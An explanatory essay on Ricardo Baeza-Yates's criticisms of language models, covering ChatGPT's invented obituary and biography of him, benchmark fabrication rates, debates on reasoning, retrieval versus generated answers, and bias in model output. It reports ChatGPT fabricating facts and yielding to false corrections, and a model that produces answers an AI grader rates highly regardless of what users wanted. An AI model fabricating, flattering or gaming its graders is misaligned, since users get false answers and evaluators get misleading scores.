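# Ricardo Baeza-Yates on generative AI and large language models

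## Who is Ricardo Baeza-Yates, and what did ChatGPT invent about him?

Ricardo Baeza-Yates is a Chilean computer scientist who studies web search, algorithms, and bias in data and software. With Berthier Ribeiro-Neto he wrote *Modern Information Retrieval*, a textbook on how search engines find and rank documents. Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, where he is a professor, calls it the most widely used reference in its discipline (UPF, 2026). Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, he has criticized in articles, interviews and talks how companies deploy generative AI, software that produces new text, images, audio or video from patterns in existing material. Most of his criticism concerns large language models (language models for short). These systems learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and chatbots use them to generate answers.

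Ricardo Baeza-Yates's *Brief Curriculum Vitae* lists a doctorate from the University of Waterloo in Canada in 1989, ten years as vice-president of research at Yahoo Labs (2006–16) and four as chief technology officer of NTENT, a search company. From January 2021 to March 2025 he was director of research at Northeastern University's Institute for Experiential AI. In 2024 he became the first computer scientist to win Chile's National Prize for Applied Sciences and Technology, as Martínez and Gutiérrez note in their interview with him, *Mi utopía es que si la IA hace todos los trabajos*. In May 2025 the Barcelona Supercomputing Center announced him as director of its new AI Institute in *Researcher Ricardo Baeza-Yates to lead the new BSC AI Institute* (2025). He left on 31 August. The centre attributed his departure to "unfulfilled mutual expectations" in a statement that AIwire published as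 *BSC to Begin Search for New AI Institute Director* (2025). Since September 2025 he has been a part-time professor at KTH, the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm.

He also has two commercial interests in the subject. He co-founded Theodora AI, a start-up that detects bias in text, and introduced himself as its chief scientist in *From Semantic to Predictive Search*, his talk at SEO Week 2025, a conference for people who work on search rankings. By April 2026 he was search chief scientist at You.com, which sells web search to companies that build on language models. Both firms stand to gain when customers distrust what a model produces unaided. But his doubts predate ChatGPT. In May 2022, Urs recorded him calling such models "very weak foundations" and asking the field for some humility in *The Power and the Pitfalls of Large Language Models*.

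### How predicting the next word can produce a falsehood

Many people first used a language model in Google's search box, where it suggests ways to finish a partly typed query. Urs uses that example to explain that language models estimate how probable each possible next word is, given some words.

Take the unfinished sentence "The capital of Chile is". A model that has processed millions of pages will give "Santiago" a very high probability, say 96%, and spread the rest thinly over other words. The program picks a word, usually one of the likeliest, adds it to the text, and runs the same calculation on the longer text. It repeats this until it has a whole answer. (Strictly, the units are often pieces of words, which makes no difference here.)

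The words "The Chilean researcher died in" call for a year or a place. The model was trained on a great many obituaries, so "2019", "2021" and "Santiago" all get some probability. If the training text contains nothing about this person's death, perhaps because the person is alive, no particular year stands out as likely. The program still has to pick something, and the result will read as smoothly as the sentence about Santiago. The basic procedure has no step that checks the result against a record of the world. A model can also generate "I don't know", but only if its training has made those words likely at that point.

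Language models have difficulty with facts about individual people. They learn the regular form of a biography from thousands of examples, but a given person's employers and dates may appear on only a handful of pages.

### The false death and the false biography

Baeza-Yates's favourite example is what ChatGPT invented about him. He described it in *¿Podemos contener a la inteligencia artificial generativa?* ("Can we contain generative AI?"), a 2023 article in the University of Chile magazine *Bits de Ciencia*, and later gave more detail at SEO Week.

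In February 2023, a Brazilian LinkedIn user posted ChatGPT's answer to his question about which leading Brazilian AI researchers had died in the past two decades. Baeza-Yates was second on the list. According to the answer, he was not Brazilian but had worked for a long time at the University of São Paulo and had died in 2021. Baeza-Yates wrote that his death was false, unless ChatGPT was writing the article. He had also never held a post at the university, though he thinks he may have visited once.

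He then questioned ChatGPT himself. It generated more false statements about his life, including that there were some reports of his death but no official announcement. When he asked for the reports, the output listed two associations that, he told the SEO Week audience, may well report his death one day. The answers in Portuguese were more specific, giving leukaemia as the cause of death and 55 as his age. He was born in 1961 and would have been 59 or 60 in 2021, so the invented age did not match the invented year of death.

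Baeza-Yates guesses that ChatGPT may have confused him with Ricardo Baeza, a man who did die in 2021, because it had no way to tell namesakes apart. This is plausible, but he offers no way to test it, and it would not explain the São Paulo post. The question probably contributed too. It was about dead researchers with a link to Brazil, so any prominent Latin American name that came up would need a death and a Brazilian job to fit.

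When OpenAI moved ChatGPT to GPT-4 in March 2023, he tried again. "Luckily I have come back to life", he wrote, but the new biography contained more false statements than the old one. He printed it and invited readers to find the seven false facts and two grammatical mistakes. The text credited him with an award that he had not yet won, and he won it in 2024. He calls that a good prediction, which is fair because such an award was likely to appear in the biography of someone like him, although the claim was still false in 2023.

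Baeza-Yates said at SEO Week that he was the only person in the world who could verify ChatGPT's biography of him, and that not even his family could. That is overstated, because his curriculum vitae is on the web and anyone who opened it could catch a wrong post or prize. But people seldom ask a chatbot about things they already know, and a reader who did not suspect an error would have no reason to look. Checking is much harder for somebody without a public record, since there may be no page to check against.

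This is only one person's experience with two early versions of ChatGPT. It shows that ChatGPT could invent a detailed false biography and keep adding to it when questioned, but not how often it did so.

### Europe's highest capital

In his other test, Baeza-Yates asked ChatGPT which capital city in Europe is the highest. The correct answer is Andorra la Vella, at about 1,000 metres. He asked the first version in December 2022, in Spanish and in English. The Spanish answer was wrong. The English answer began with a false start and then gave the right capital, but incorrectly added that Bern was the second highest. He compares this to a student who loses marks by writing more than the question asked for, to show off. By April 2023 the answer had changed again, to Madrid, which is also wrong.

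He suspected that OpenAI had at first trained ChatGPT separately for each language and later switched to translating questions into English and the answers back. He was probably wrong, because the models behind ChatGPT learned from one mixed body of text, most of it English, with no separate translation stage. A simpler explanation is that the likely continuations of a question differ between Spanish and English, and a fact that is common in English text may be rare in Spanish text.

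The variation bothers him more than the individual mistakes. He argues that if the answer depends on the language, the version and the phrasing, chatbots are building a new tower of Babel, more divisive than the original because it separates people by what they believe and know as well as how they speak. He imagines people quarrelling, each sure of being right and citing the same chatbot. He says a serious search engine should give the same answer in every language. Ordinary search engines do not meet that standard either, since a query and its translation bring up different pages. But they list their sources, so two people who disagree can at least see what each of them was reading.

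The same article describes another kind of instability. When Baeza-Yates corrected ChatGPT, it apologised at once, even when his correction was false. Its confident tone therefore didn't mean its answer was settled, and a user with a wrong idea could talk it into agreeing.

### "Chamullar", and why he rejects "hallucination"

Such errors are usually called "hallucinations". Baeza-Yates used the word himself in 2023, in quotation marks, but has since come to oppose it. He suggests the Chilean verb *chamullar* instead, which roughly means to bluff with invented but convincing detail. The person doing it sometimes turns out to be right. At SEO Week he said the only good English equivalent he knew was impolite.

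It would be inaccurate to say that the model lies, because a liar has to know what is true, and Baeza-Yates thinks a language model does not. It has no database of knowledge and only predicts the most likely next word. He also objects to "hallucination", because a person who hallucinates perceives something that is not there, while a model, in his view, perceives nothing and simply makes errors. He called the word good marketing, because it describes a fault in terms of a human capacity that the product lacks. In 2023 he had also complained that it was too mild, since the press had by then reported chatbots falsely accusing people of child abuse.

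The objection is part of a wider campaign against describing software in human terms. In Graells-Garrido's interview with him in *De Beauchef a Silicon Valley*, Baeza-Yates prefers to say that models process and generate data, not that they read or write. He admits that the habit is hard to break, and at SEO Week he caught himself saying that ChatGPT "thinks".

By that rule, *chamullar* is not much better. People bluff to impress somebody, and Baeza-Yates says that models have no intentions. He seems to see the problem, since he told the same audience that these machines need their own verb. A plainer term is "fabrication", meaning a false statement that a model generates as if it were fact. It describes the output without making a claim about what, if anything, goes on inside the model.

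### How often models fabricate now

His examples come from the first months of ChatGPT, and today's models are far more capable. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, tries to measure whether they still make up answers when they don't know. Its benchmark, AA-Omniscience, consists of factual questions in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. The firm records whether the model answers correctly, wrongly or in part, or declines to answer.

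Results varied widely in the autumn of 2026. On Artificial Analysis' page for *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October version of the test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest "hallucination rate", 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon followed at 11%. The firm's November article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% and GPT-6.2 Sol at 55%, both at their highest effort setting.

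It is easy to misread these figures. A rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of Astra's answers are false. Artificial Analysis leaves out every question that the model got right, and asks what share of the remainder it answered wrongly when it could have declined:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

So the share of all questions that end in a false answer is much smaller. Astra ranked second for accuracy, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which got 66% right. If Astra also got 66 questions in 100 right, it would have got about 20 wrong, or 59% of the other 34. Carbon's results can be estimated from its net score of 54 on the benchmark, which is in effect the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. With a rate of 11%, that score implies that Carbon got about 59% of the questions right and 4 or 5% wrong, and gave a partial answer or none to the rest.

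These questions are also difficult, since the October version dropped those that had become easy for models, so models are unlikely to give false answers to one in five everyday questions. The benchmark is best seen as a measure of how a model performs at the limits of its knowledge, and ChatGPT was at those limits when it wrote about Baeza-Yates.

Language models may guess so often partly because of how developers and testers score them. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A model with a 20% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining. Any chance of being right, however small, makes guessing the better choice, so a developer who tunes a model to do well on such tests will get a model that guesses. For the net score on AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis adds a point for a right answer, subtracts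 one for a wrong answer, and does neither when the model declines. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, so answering is better than declining only if *p* is more than one half.

It seems developers can quickly change what they reward. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% on the earlier version of the benchmark, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro*, and the Gemini 4 models that followed scored 4% and 11%. The versions differ, so the comparison is rough, but removing easy questions should not change this rate very much because it ignores correct answers. When Argon came out, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) credited the model's gains partly to fewer hallucinations.

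The low rates are hard to reconcile with one part of Baeza-Yates's explanation. A model with no information about which of its statements were likely to be true could reduce its errors only by declining questions at random, which would reduce its right answers at the same rate. Carbon did much better. By the estimate above, it could not fully answer some 40% of the questions, but when it did give a full answer, it was right more than nine times in ten. Something in the system tracks, imperfectly, how reliable its answers are. Astra's 59%, however, fits his description of a bluffer quite well. Astra is one of the strongest models on the market and was right more often than almost any rival, but when it did not have the answer, it usually gave one anyway.

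## Do language models understand anything, and should they replace search engines?

Baeza-Yates answers no to both questions, and his second answer is based largely on his first. In his SEO Week talk, he said that language models do not read, write or see, because doing so requires understanding, "and they don't understand anything". He said they do not think either, and "they don't reason at all". He hates hearing his colleagues call what models do "reasoning". If he is right, a chatbot answers a query with a guess, without understanding what the guess means.

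### Cats, maps and parrots

Baeza-Yates gives the example of an image classifier, a program that labels pictures. Changing one pixel in a picture of a cat can make the classifier label it a dog with high confidence, and changing another can switch the label back to cat. He concludes that nobody really knows what such systems learn, but that it is not what people learn. That seems right, but an attacker has to search for a pixel that works, and an image classifier is not a language model. A program can evidently label most pictures correctly in a very unhuman way, which leaves open whether a chatbot understands a sentence.

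He also says that language models can miss context. The word "chile" means a hot pepper in Mexico but not in Chile. He said he would start to consider a model smart when it could tell what he meant, something today's chatbots do easily.

One of his examples is a map of the United States, drawn by ChatGPT, in which almost half the states were wrong and Alaska was in the south. When he asked why Alaska was there, ChatGPT answered that maps usually show it there, which is true of the many maps that put Alaska in a box at the bottom. He granted that this was a good guess. In a picture of New York, the Statue of Liberty and the Empire State Building were under water. These are bad pictures, but many people who know where Alaska is could not draw the fifty states, so the map is better evidence of how well ChatGPT could draw in 2025 than of how much it understood.

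He is less certain about parrots. In 2021, the linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots", by which they meant that the models string words together by probability without regard to what the words mean. Baeza-Yates asked his audience whether the parrot was smart and said he still didn't know. He thinks a parrot understands nothing, but that if it says good morning every morning and never at night, it understands something. He was joking, but whether a speaker uses words at the right time is a usable test. Language models pass it far more often than parrots do, so if he accepts it, he has to give up the claim that the models understand nothing.

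He objects to human verbs because "powerful imitations create powerful illusions". He asked his audience not to humanise technology (the automatic transcript has "dehumanize", plainly a mishearing). He follows Joseph Weizenbaum, who in 1966 wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated conversation so well that people grew fond of it. Weizenbaum later turned against AI and warned that we must never confuse computers with humans. The warning is sensible, but verbs may not be the main problem. Programmers have said for decades that computers "read" files, and nobody has been fooled. Baeza-Yates also describes chatbots in human terms himself, telling the same audience that they are naive and believe everything he says.

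### What the results of 2026 refute

"They don't reason at all" could mean that nothing in the system understands what the words mean. It could also mean that models cannot get from premises to a conclusion by valid steps, or cannot do so reliably. Whether their output is useful is a separate question. Baeza-Yates calls some of what they do amazing and recommends them for summarizing answers and expanding queries.

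Mathematics is a good test of reasoning because one invalid step is enough to invalidate a proof. In autumn 2026 OpenAI announced an AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, meaning that the theory physicists use for the carriers of the strong nuclear force is mathematically well defined. The proof is written in a formal language, so a computer can check every step. A committee of five physicists and mathematicians explained that the hard part of its job was deciding whether OpenAI had proved the theorem it announced (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). The first formal theorem was "a bit too weak" to show this, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction uses.

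In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. "Linear time" means that the work grows in proportion to the size of the network. The best earlier method that used no random choices exceeded linear time by a factor that stays below 5 for any network anyone could build, and removing that factor had been an open problem for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose wife spent about two years on the problem, quotes the paper's account of its origin in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). According to that account, the main ideas "were entirely generated by AI", namely GPT-6.2 Astra. The three human authors verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it.

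The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to what Baeza-Yates means by common sense, which is knowing what to do when seeing a thing for the first time. It puts a model in small turn-based games without instructions, and the model has to work out the rules and the goal by experiment. People can solve all of them. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to results quoted in Mowshowitz's (2026) *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The setup matters because it determines what the model retains. According to ARC Prize's analysis of the previous version, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard setup carries forward only the notes the model selects, while the adapted one also preserves its working state between requests. That previous version already needed fewer actions than the median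 human tester on 96% of levels.

These results refute the claim that language models cannot reason, if reasoning means reaching new conclusions by valid steps. Baeza-Yates could reply that the models only imitate reasoning, but an imitation of a proof should have a gap that the checker would find. When AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, Aaronson made this point with a sarcastic headline, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

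Whether a model has inner understanding is still an open question, since a system with no inner life can produce a valid proof. Baeza-Yates may also hold that reasoning requires understanding by definition. In that case, no result could count against his claim, but it would no longer predict anything about what a model can do.

Baeza-Yates is more convincing about reliability. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45% of them with code in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Three of the papers without such code have since been retracted because of a sign error, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on the mathematics blog Xena. As of 20 November, Aaronson knew of several AI results without a Lean certificate that had needed retraction, but none with one. So the same technology that can settle a decades-old problem can still make a sign error.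 Models also still struggle with context. Mowshowitz finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted.

### From finding documents to predicting answers

Baeza-Yates argues against "predictive search", his term for answering a query by generating a likely answer instead of retrieving documents. He starts with how search engines used to work. A classic engine keeps an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word. It looks up the query's words, collects the documents and ranks them. It mostly ignores word order and small connecting words, so it treats "lunch in Times Square at noon" much like a warning not to go south of Times Square after noon for lunch. Baeza-Yates says this crude trick nevertheless works more than 90% of the time.

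NTENT, where Baeza-Yates was chief technology officer, added what he calls classic semantic search. Its engine used dictionaries of people and places, a map of how concepts relate, and linguistic rules. It could turn "I bought a watch at the store on Monday" into a template with a buyer, an object, a place and a date. Other ways of saying the same thing would produce the same template. For an ambiguous query such as "bond", it estimated what the user wanted and passed the query to separate programs for films, finance, music and so on.

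Newer engines use vectors. A neural network turns each query and document into a long list of numbers, based on the contexts in which words appear, and the engine looks for documents whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the query's. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) ÷ (|*q*| |*d*|)

The vectors (1, 2) and (2, 4) point the same way, so their cosine is 1, although one is twice as long as the other. Vectors at right angles have a cosine of 0, and the engine treats them as unrelated. Comparing vectors this way lets a search for "car" find a page that only mentions "automobile". The comparison is slow, so many engines first use the old index to pick one or two hundred candidates and rank only those by vector. Baeza-Yates calls this "pseudo semantic search" because it is a good guess and not knowledge, but the user still gets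 documents.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system retrieves the best documents and puts them into the model's prompt along with the query, and the model writes an answer. Baeza-Yates calls RAG "a bad patch" for the problems of language models. He argues that the retrieved documents already contain the answer, and generation only saves the user from reading them. It can also introduce errors that were not in the documents. He told Graells-Garrido that RAG works well in very narrow contexts but can go wrong in open ones, and that developers should be especially careful in fields like health.

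Baeza-Yates's new employer, You.com, complicates this because it was one of the first suppliers of the patch. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a report by Hagen, Mothe and colleagues on a week-long seminar of search researchers in September 2025, names the company's chatbot as one of the first public prototypes of this kind of search.

He said that even a classic semantic engine would "never understand the way we do", so lack of understanding cannot be his whole objection. He values the older systems because users can see where the information came from and judge it for themselves.

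Here he draws on Bender and Chirag Shah, both at the University of Washington, who made the case in a paper published months before ChatGPT. Shah told UW News in 2022 that they had examined 16 ways people look for information and found that a language model could serve only a couple. Bender gave the example of searching for a nurse's advice line for a sick friend. Google displayed a number for the university, but the friend had the wrong health plan, waited a long time on hold and got no help. A person would have asked about the plan first. Bender also described a search for the ugliest language in India, for which Google had returned a name when it should have challenged the question.

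Both of these failures came from short extracts that Google copied from web pages, not from a chatbot. They are good arguments against giving people a single answer without its context, whatever technology produces it. A chatbot can at least ask which health plan the friend has, though it might not.

Specialists disagree about whether RAG will replace ranked search for end users. When Hagen and colleagues put the question to participants before the seminar, 16 of the 30 who replied said no and 13 said yes. One working group concluded that RAG is superior when the user needs a synthesis of many sources. Another proposed reversing RAG into "generation-augmented retrieval", in which models help people find and use sources. Baeza-Yates recommends something close to this.

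### Is a rarely wrong search engine worse than a bad one?

Another argument he takes from Bender is that if a system is right 95% of the time, people will trust it and stop checking. He put this more strongly to Graells-Garrido, saying that a search engine that is wrong 1% of the time is worse than one that is wrong half the time, because people will trust the more accurate one completely and very few of them know the right answer to a hard question.

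Suppose people put 100 questions to each engine. What matters is how many errors get past them:

uncaught errors = errors × (1 − share that users catch)

The accurate engine makes one error for every 50 the bad engine makes. If nobody checks the accurate engine's answers, the bad engine's users must catch more than 98% of its errors for fewer to get through. If the accurate engine's users catch half of its errors, that threshold rises to more than 99%. With Bender's original figure of 95%, and again no checking of the accurate engine, the threshold is 90%.

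People are unlikely to do that well, for the reason Baeza-Yates gives. If few users know the answer to a hard question, few can tell which half of the bad engine's answers are false. They might learn to ignore the engine, which would make it harmless but useless. So the argument fails as a general claim. It does work when one uncaught error does far more harm than many missing answers, as with the dose of a dangerous drug. Someone asking about that may be better off getting no answer and calling a pharmacist.

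His elevator comparison depends on the same assumption. He asked the audience whether they would take an elevator with a sign saying it works 99% of the time. He wouldn't, especially if a computer scientist had built it. People picture the other 1% as a fall down the shaft. If it meant that the doors stayed shut and they had to take the stairs, most would still try the elevator. In the same talk, he said that handling 95% of queries well is good enough for most people in classic search. These views are compatible because people can usually spot a bad list of links but may not be able to tell a false answer from a true one.

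The comparison depends on how many errors people catch, but he gives no figure for this. Recent evidence suggests that people trust answers too much in some settings and too little in others. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) cites research on people who relied on models' answers even when they were false. It adds that citations do not fully solve the problem, since a model can misrepresent its sources, and that users will probably click warnings away like cookie banners. But it also describes a randomized study in which ChatGPT alone reasoned better about complex medical cases than doctors using it, possibly because the doctors distrusted correct output.

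### Laziness and lost skills

Baeza-Yates would object to predictive search even if it were always right. A search that takes some effort leads people to check things, see other views and learn something they were not looking for, and a finished answer removes the need to do so. At SEO Week he asked who could find a place in New York without GPS and counted one or two people. He has a similar worry about writing, since someone who can no longer write a letter has lost the thinking that goes into it. "Laziness produces mediocrity", he said, and he advises doctoral students not to generate text with chatbots, even when doing so is faster and the result is almost as good.

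Some evidence supports this. Sadeddine and colleagues point to experiments from 2024 in which people performed better with a language model but, after losing access to it, did worse than people who had never had one. They also cite evidence that texts written with a model's help are more alike. About search itself, they say only that critical thinking could suffer, as the sense of direction has with GPS. The cognitive working group at the seminar that Hagen and colleagues report on likewise saw a risk of cognitive decline if people routinely leave synthesis to RAG. It proposed "scaffolding", meaning support that leaves part of the work to the user.

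That seems a better response than avoiding the tools. People lose a skill when they stop practising it, so the damage depends on which tasks they hand over and what they do with the time they save. A student who lets a model write every essay may never learn to build an argument, while someone who uses it to find a bus timetable loses very little.

### Models that grade search results

To improve a search engine, its developers need to know which results are good. People used to grade them, but that is slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models. Many experiments have found that the models' grades agree well with people's. Baeza-Yates cautions that models grade more leniently than people, that different models give different grades, that they can miss subtle differences, and that people can manipulate them. He worries most that they favour results ranked by other language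 models. Some researchers also report a bias towards machine-written text, though he notes that a later paper did not confirm it.

Human assessors have always disagreed about relevance, although he says that good ones should give the same answer, so inconsistency does not count against models in particular. The favouritism is more serious, because it can make a system look better without improving it. In a talk summarised by Hagen and colleagues, Laura Dietz of the University of New Hampshire called this "circularity". It is worst when developers just ask a model to grade an answer. Checking the answer against a list of facts it should contain works better, unless the system can guess what is on the list. Mowshowitz reports a related problem with GPT-6.2 Astra, which seems very good at producing answers that an AI grader will rate highly, even where the user wanted something else.

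### The hybrid remedy

Baeza-Yates wants a hybrid system that combines neural networks with the explicit knowledge and logical rules of classic semantic search, and that checks facts before any output reaches the user. He thinks common sense will be the hardest part to add. Sadeddine and colleagues describe a similar line of research, in which language models draw their facts from structured knowledge bases.

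Part of this has happened, though not quite as he imagined. When GPT-6 Astra played the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize observed that it wrote down their mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state of play and plan moves. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued for such symbolic methods, calls this "extraordinarily vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but adds that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is. Astra worked out the rules while playing, whereas people had supplied them at NTENT, so a language model may be able to learn to produce explicit logic without engineers having to add it.

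Computer-checked mathematics fits his design more closely. A language model proposes a proof, and a separate program that works purely by logic accepts or rejects each step. These results most clearly contradict his claim that models cannot reason, but they are also the best evidence for his remedy. Web search has no equivalent checker, because a program cannot derive from axioms whether a Chilean professor died in 2021. It has to find a reliable document and check the claim against it, which depends on the kind of retrieval he has worked on since before the web.

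## What does he say models take from the web, and what do they put back?

Baeza-Yates studied bias on the web for years before ChatGPT. He uses "bias" to mean a systematic skew, for instance towards one gender, language or culture. The web has plenty of it, partly because a small group of people writes most of its content. In one set of Amazon reviews he analysed, 4% of the active users wrote half the reviews. About 2,000 people, or 0.04% of registered editors, wrote the first version of half the articles on English Wikipedia.

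In 2018 he described how such skews reinforce themselves. A blogger looks up a topic, reads the pages the search engine ranks highest, copies some passages and publishes a new post. Pages that rank well get more clicks, which helps them keep ranking well, so the next blogger is likely to copy the same material. Ten years earlier, he and his colleagues had found that about 35% of the content on the Chilean web duplicated something else. Language models speed up this loop. They learn from the web's text, people publish the models' output, and later models may learn from that output.

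### Stereotypes

In a talk described in Complexity Science Hub's *AI*, he gave the example of a study in which researchers asked GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, to continue the words "Two Muslims walk into a". It generated a list of violent endings before it produced a reasonable one. This result is now old and provides little evidence about current models.

At SEO Week, Baeza-Yates said that more than 90% of the bias in documents is gender bias, which his company Theodora AI detects, starting with Spanish. Its software might replace a claim that women cry and men don't with a statement that all people may cry but express their emotions differently. The 90% figure probably depends on what the software can find. Spanish marks gender on most nouns and adjectives, so a program can detect gender bias more easily than contempt for the poor.

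Sun (2026), in *From Language to Country to Valence*, removed those grammatical clues by making six models choose between whole pairs, such as "he" with the masculine word for engineer or "she" with the feminine one. Spanish had the highest gender score of the four languages, 0.31, against 0.25 for English. But the score measures how consistently a model makes the same choice, so a model that always went against the stereotype would get the maximum of 1, and one that chose at random would average 0.25. The Spanish result, which also came from old models, therefore does not show that the models were more sexist in Spanish.

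The best evidence on recent models comes from Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*. They had 23 models write some 650,000 short stories in ten languages, including Spanish. Each prompt fixed one fact about the main character, such as religion or job, and left the model to fill in the rest. The researchers then looked for traits that turned up unusually often with that fact:

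lift = share of these characters with the trait ÷ share of all characters with the trait

They kept statistically significant associations with a lift of at least 2, and asked 247 people in the UK which ones reinforced harmful stereotypes. Every model produced between 20 and 45 associations that the raters judged harmful. Twelve models, for example, gave Jewish characters jobs in finance at least twice as often as characters in general. More capable models did no better. Yet Claude Opus scores 99.7% on BBQ, a standard test that asks questions about people from different groups, so a model can evidently answer such questions correctly and still put harmful stereotypes in its stories.

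Most of the researchers work for Giskard AI, a company that tests AI systems, so they have an interest in finding faults, but they have released their data and code. They also found that telling a model not to use stereotypes reduced the number of harmful associations, while asking it for diverse and inclusive characters did not.

Graells-Garrido asked Baeza-Yates which biases to watch for in Spanish-language AI. He named classism and local idioms, but thought most biases apply in any language. The stories suggest that language matters more than he thought, since roughly half of the harmful associations appeared in only one or two of the ten languages.

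In *SESGO* (2025), Robles, Bernal and colleagues tested his other guess with more than 4,000 Spanish prompts, many based on Latin American sayings. Some prompts left out the information needed to answer, so the model should have replied that it could not tell. On a scale where 0 is ideal, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.02 for class but 0.29 for migrants, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.07 and 0.51. Both models showed little classism, the prejudice he had singled out. The researchers suggest that developers had mostly tackled US prejudices about migrants, which differ from, say, Colombian prejudices about Venezuelans. All six models they tested were small and are now dated.

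### Seven continents and cultural colonisation

Baeza-Yates uses the term "cultural colonisation" for the spread of one culture's assumptions through models trained mostly on its texts. His favourite example, which he gave to Martínez and Gutiérrez, is the number of continents. He said a chatbot will answer seven because people in the United States count North and South America separately. Many Latin Americans learn at school that America is one continent. He fears that on more complicated subjects people will absorb another culture's answers and lose their own without noticing.

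The number of continents is a good example because it depends on convention. A chatbot that answers only "seven" presents a convention as a fact, when it could easily mention the other counts. His explanation of the convention is weaker. He told the SEO Week audience that someone in the US split America in two to avoid being grouped with Latin Americans, but he offered no evidence. Schools in Britain and India also teach seven, so it isn't only a US answer.

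In 2023 Baeza-Yates based the charge of colonisation on his doubtful theory that ChatGPT translated everything through English, but the charge doesn't depend on that theory. If most of the training text comes from one culture, that culture's assumptions can appear in a model's answers in any language. *Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models were asked in Chinese about the colour of a wedding dress and often answered white, although the traditional colour in China is red.

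Sharing a language with a richer country doesn't ensure that models cover a culture equally well, either. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026) describes a test of over 26,000 questions drawn from Wikipedia articles about popular culture and society. The models did better on questions about Spain than on questions about Latin America.

Kerche and colleagues also measured where the news in chatbots' answers comes from. They put questions about 1,901 events in nine Latin American countries to three search engines and four language models with web access. For searches made from within a country in its own language, only 41.3% of the news outlets the search engines returned were domestic. The models' share was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower. These were older models, such as GPT-4o mini, but their lower share supports Baeza-Yates. The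 size of the difference weakens his case, though, because most of the imbalance was already present in the search engines he prefers.

In another of his examples, a Chilean professor who used Google in English looked up "in allusion to" and got a sample sentence about friends planning to rob a bank. Baeza-Yates took this for a stereotype about Latinos and was sure that a user in the US would see something else, but he did not say that anyone had checked. Kerche and colleagues ran their own queries with the location set to Latin America and then to the US. Doing the same with the professor's query would take a few minutes and would help test his claim.

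### Does half of humanity lack access?

People whom models represent badly may also be unable to use them. At SEO Week, Baeza-Yates said that more than half of the world's population has no access to generative AI, and he asked his audience not to talk about "democratizing AI". By his figures, 10% of people speak none of the 200 or so languages that models support, 35% have no internet and 25% are too young. He also said that some are too old, but gave no figure, and he acknowledged that the groups overlap.

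If the three groups are independent of each other, the share of people with access is

0.90 × 0.65 × 0.75 ≈ 0.44

so about 56% are excluded. The figure could be as low as 35% if the smaller groups fall entirely within the largest, or as high as 70% if no one belongs to two of them.

His internet figure is out of date. The UN's telecommunications agency, ITU (2026), estimates that 76% of people are now online. With 24% offline, the same calculation gives an excluded share of 49%, with a possible range of 25% to 59%. The real share is probably below 49%, because the excluded groups overlap more than chance would predict. Speakers of small languages often live where connections are poor, and toddlers are both too young and mostly offline.

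It is also odd to count toddlers, since a two-year-old without a chatbot is hardly a victim of inequality. If children are left out and internet use among everyone else is also 76%, the excluded share drops to about 32%. "More than half" is therefore hard to defend in 2026. But Baeza-Yates was mainly worried about the gap between rich and poor countries, which is still huge. Internet use is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones, according to *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿* (王, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

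### Copying the news

Models also take the text itself. Baeza-Yates told the SEO Week audience that a model sometimes reproduces a newspaper article almost word for word, perhaps with three or four words missing. "That is not fair use. That is plagiarism", he said. Fair use is the US legal doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted work without the copyright holder's permission.

He attributes the copying to the size of the models, which are large enough to memorise a sequence of words that appears in only one article. A model can then reproduce the passage by predicting each next word. If it gives each correct word a probability of 99%, it will reproduce a 100-word passage without a mistake about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). At 90%, it will almost never do so. An article that many websites have copied is also easier to memorise than one that appeared once.

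Plagiarism and copyright infringement are different offences. Plagiarism is presenting someone else's work as one's own, so giving credit avoids it. Infringement is copying protected expression without permission or a legal excuse such as fair use, whether or not the source is credited. A chatbot that reproduces a whole article under the reporter's name may therefore infringe copyright without plagiarising. Copyright does not protect facts, so rewriting the reporter's discoveries in new words without credit may be plagiarism but not infringement. Baeza-Yates is probably right that reciting an entire article is hard to excuse as fair use, but he gives the wrong reason.

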